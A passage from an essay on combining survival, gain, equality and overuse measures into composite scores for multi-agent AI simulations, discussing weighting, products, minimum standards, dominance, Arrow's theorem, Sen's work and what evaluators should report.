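where m is survival time, q is the survival rate, R is the average gain per agent, e is equality and o is the avoidance of overuse. Each is rescaled so that 1 is best. The paper gives double weight to m, q and o because they directly assess sustainability.

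The 2024 results of Piatti and colleagues show how other weights could change a ranking. The figures below use 120 tons per agent, the sustainable catch over 12 months, as the maximum gain.

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Survival rate | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Gain | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Equality | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Avoidance of overuse | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Score with the 2026 weights | 0.633 | 0.630 |
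| Score with equal weights | 0.647 | 0.650 |

Claude leads when survival gets extra weight, and otherwise GPT-4 Turbo leads. Neither lead is very reliable, because the margins of error for average survival time alone are almost three months.

Weights matter less when the differences are large. In the 2026 experiment, agents were told how they felt about one another. Changing every relationship from hostile to friendly in groups of three GPT-4.1 agents raised the score by about 81 points out of 100, and a difference that large would remain under almost any reasonable choice of weights.

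A low score is harder to interpret. Groups running Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B emptied the resource in the first month of every run, yet both would score about 0.31. Most of that comes from equality and from individual harvests that did not count as overuse. A reader who saw only the score might think these groups were about a third of the way to success.

The score also counts survival twice, since the survival rate is the share of runs that reach the maximum survival time. Together the two measures have half the weight, and they would have two fifths even if all the measures were weighted equally. The OECD handbook recommends checking for such overlaps and adds that equal weighting is still a form of weighting. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for AI systems that control physical machines, instead treats equal weighting as a neutral default. But it also recommends publishing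 every component beside the combined score, ranking systems under at least three sets of weights, and flagging any system whose rank changes, which would include both models in the table.

The same formula can also measure different things in different games. Niranjani and colleagues used the Societal Stability Score in three games, and counted attacks and thefts as "conflict" in one, money spent on punishment in another, and deceptive or rejected proposals in the third.

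### A product

Multiplying the survival share, the total and one minus the Gini coefficient gives 40 for A, 19 for B and 61 for C. Like Nash welfare, this score is zero if any part of it is zero, and rescaling a part does not change the ranking. But as long as no part is zero, a gain in one can still make up for a loss in another. The death of two agents in ten would lower C's score no more than a 20% fall in its total would.

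The best-known score of this kind is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Until 2010 it was an ordinary average of the three (Anand, *Recasting Human Development Measures*, 2018). It is now their geometric mean, the cube root of their product (UNDP, *Technical Notes*, 2025). One of the people behind the change defended it in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a post for New York University's Development Research Institute, arguing that the less you have of something, the more you benefit from getting more of it.

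The economist Martin Ravallion agreed with that aim, but he replied in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that a different formula could have achieved it without the product's questionable features. His main complaint was that the new index put a much lower value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones. The same thing happens with the ten agents. If all ten are alive and share 40 units, one death lowers the score as much as losing 4 units. If they share 100, one death lowers it as much as losing 10. This is the main weakness of a product, and it is serious for anyone who thinks a life is worth the same everywhere.

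"Product" is also ambiguous. If it means the agents' own payoffs multiplied together, as in Nash welfare, A scores over a million, B scores 91 and C scores 0, so C drops from first place to last.

### A floor

An evaluator can instead discard every outcome that fails a minimum standard and choose the one with the highest total welfare from the rest. If the standard requires everyone to survive, it rules out C, and B has the highest total of those left. If it also requires everyone to have at least 2, only A is left.

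The case for a minimum standard is that gains elsewhere should not make up for certain losses. The OECD handbook makes a similar point about comparing countries. If economic growth cannot make up for environmental damage, neither adding nor multiplying the scores is suitable. A minimum standard is also easy to explain and check.

The main weakness of a minimum standard is that a tiny shortfall can decide whether an outcome passes. With a floor of 2, a society in which nine agents have 50 and one has 1.99 fails, while A passes with 4 each. Sometimes no outcome passes. In Rehm's fishery with scarce fish, "everyone survives" might have ruled out every option, and the evaluator would have needed a second rule, such as saving as many as possible. When outcomes are uncertain, a ban on any risk of death also rules out nearly everything. The standard then has to set a maximum probability of death,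 and somebody has to decide how much welfare to give up to lower that probability.

Minimum standards based on rights can also rule out outcomes that everyone prefers. Sen showed in 1970 that giving each person the final say over some personal matters can conflict with the principle that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes. A minimum standard can conflict with this principle in a simpler way. A rule against giving any delivery firm the 3 a.m. slot also forbids a schedule in which one firm takes that slot for a generous payment, even if all four firms want this. In cases like this, letting people waive the right solves the problem, provided they are free to refuse.

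### Separate measures

The last method is to publish the measures separately and discard only the dominated outcomes. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A society in which all ten live with 3 each is discarded because A dominates it. This method requires no weights, and people who disagree about the value of a life can still agree on which outcomes to discard.

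But this method often fails to produce a decision. None of A, B and C dominates another on survival, total, minimum and Sen's measure. The test doesn't rule out D either, because D has the highest total. The more measures there are, the fewer outcomes the test rules out. If ten outcomes were ranked at random on each measure, about three would be undominated with two measures and about eight with five. With eleven indicators, as in Emergence World, the test would rule out almost none.

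The methods work better together than alone. A sensible order is to apply a minimum standard to the few losses that no gain elsewhere should justify, then remove dominated outcomes, then report the separate measures for the outcomes that remain. Weights are necessary only if somebody still has to pick a single outcome, and who should set them is partly a question of fair procedure.

### Why the measures cannot just vote

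It might seem possible to avoid weights by letting each measure vote.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | B | C | A |
| Minimum | A | B | C |
| Sen's measure | C | A | B |

Two of the three measures put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle. Adding survival as a fourth measure would leave A unbeaten, but survival partly duplicates the minimum, since any death reduces the minimum to 0.

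Such circles also occur with real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters ranking 23 language models on an exam with 57 subjects. They found a circle among some of the models in 51 subjects. Averaging the models' ranks avoids circles, but in 44 subjects they found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others, much as adding society D did. Because they searched for such cases, the counts show that the problem can arise in most subjects, not that it affects most comparisons.

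The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule escapes all of these problems. His theorem concerns rules that turn several rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. No such rule can do all of the following:

- work for every possible combination of rankings
- always produce a consistent order, with no circles
- put one option above another whenever every individual ranking does
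- avoid always following the same individual ranking
- decide between two options using only how the rankings place those two.

The theorem covers only rules that use rankings and ignore amounts, so it doesn't show that every way of combining standards is arbitrary. On the total, B is ahead of C by 4 units and ahead of A by 60, but a ranking records only the order. A weighted sum with fixed scales uses the amounts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but somebody has to decide how much of one measure is worth how much of another.

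Majority voting also works if the rankings fit certain patterns. With three options and an odd number of voters, it works if one option is never ranked last. (In the example, each society is ranked last once.) Gordienko and colleagues looked for a general version of this pattern, in which the options lie along a line and each measure peaks at one point, as a person's comfort does with room temperature. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, 1,426 had this pattern in all 57 subjects.

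The philosopher Susan Hurley went further and argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral standards at all. A voter could have ranked A, B and C differently, but ranking them by total welfare can give only one order, so the rule for combining standards does not need to handle every combination of rankings. This argument is convincing for a single choice between known outcomes, but less so for a benchmark, because its designers have to fix the rule before they know what the groups will do.

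### What Sen added

Arrow was originally writing about people's preferences, and using only rankings leaves out even more information there. Suppose the ten agents know their own positions and vote for the outcome that is best for them. C beats A by eight votes to two and beats B by seven to three. The two agents who prefer A to C would die under C, but their ballots show only the preference.

Arrow excluded such information because he thought comparisons between different people's utilities were meaningless. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture, explains that allowing them removes the impossibility. Comparing levels of utility is enough, because if we can say that the worst-off agent in A is better off than the worst-off agent in C, we can rank societies by how well off their worst-off agent is. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help unless we can also compare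 different people. Without such comparisons, we also cannot say anything worthwhile about inequality (Nobel Prize press release on Sen's work).

The comparisons need not be exact. Sen's example is that we can tell without a precise scale that Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of all the other Romans. In the three societies, moving from A to C brings eight agents 8 units each and costs two agents 4 units each. C therefore ranks above A by total unless a unit is worth more than eight times as much to the two who die. The ranking of B above C is far more fragile. Moving from C to B brings gains of 81 and losses of 77, so the ranking would reverse if a unit were worth about 6% more to the losers.

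Sen's reply makes it possible to use the total, the minimum or his own measure consistently, but it does not settle which one to use.

### What to report

Whatever method evaluators choose, they should publish enough information for readers to apply a different one. This includes a list of everyone whose results they counted, including outsiders, and separate figures for groups with different roles. Borah, for example, reports overuse separately for the powerful agent and the others, because a combined figure would not show who was responsible.

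The report should also state the outcome used for comparison. If the richest agent in B could give 9 units to each of the others, all ten would have 10. That society would be at least as good as A, B and C on every measure in the first table, so there would be no need to choose among the three. If such transfers are impossible, the report should explain why.

The time horizon can also change the ranking. Suppose the payoffs are annual, A can continue for 30 years, and B and C run out of resources after ten. A then has the highest total, at 1,200 compared with 1,000 for B and 960 for C.

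How deaths are counted matters at least as much. Counting only survivors gives C a minimum of 12, a Gini coefficient of 0 and a score of 12 on Sen's measure, so it beats A and B on two of these measures and ties with A on the third. Counting a death as 0 is also a choice. If each death counts as less than about −10, A ranks above C on Sen's measure, and if it counts as less than −28, A also has the higher total. Evaluators should therefore report both the number of deaths and the value they assigned to each.

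Newcomers can hide deaths. If C replaced its two dead agents with newcomers who also got 12, it would have ten living members and a total of 120. Reporting the original members and the newcomers separately prevents this.

Finally, the report should describe any disturbance the evaluators tried, how many groups recovered, how long they took, and each measure with and without the disturbance. In Piatti and colleagues' experiment, a selfish newcomer nearly halved the average gain, and equality was 0.72 instead of 0.94. The 2026 composite score would have been only 24% lower, at 0.56 instead of 0.74. Even the separate averages do not show how much of the loss fell on the four original agents.

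A report on society C could still be short. It would cover the ten original members and no outsiders over one year, and give A and B as the alternatives, with no transfers possible. It would count the two deaths as 0 and state that there were no newcomers and that recovery from disturbances is unknown.
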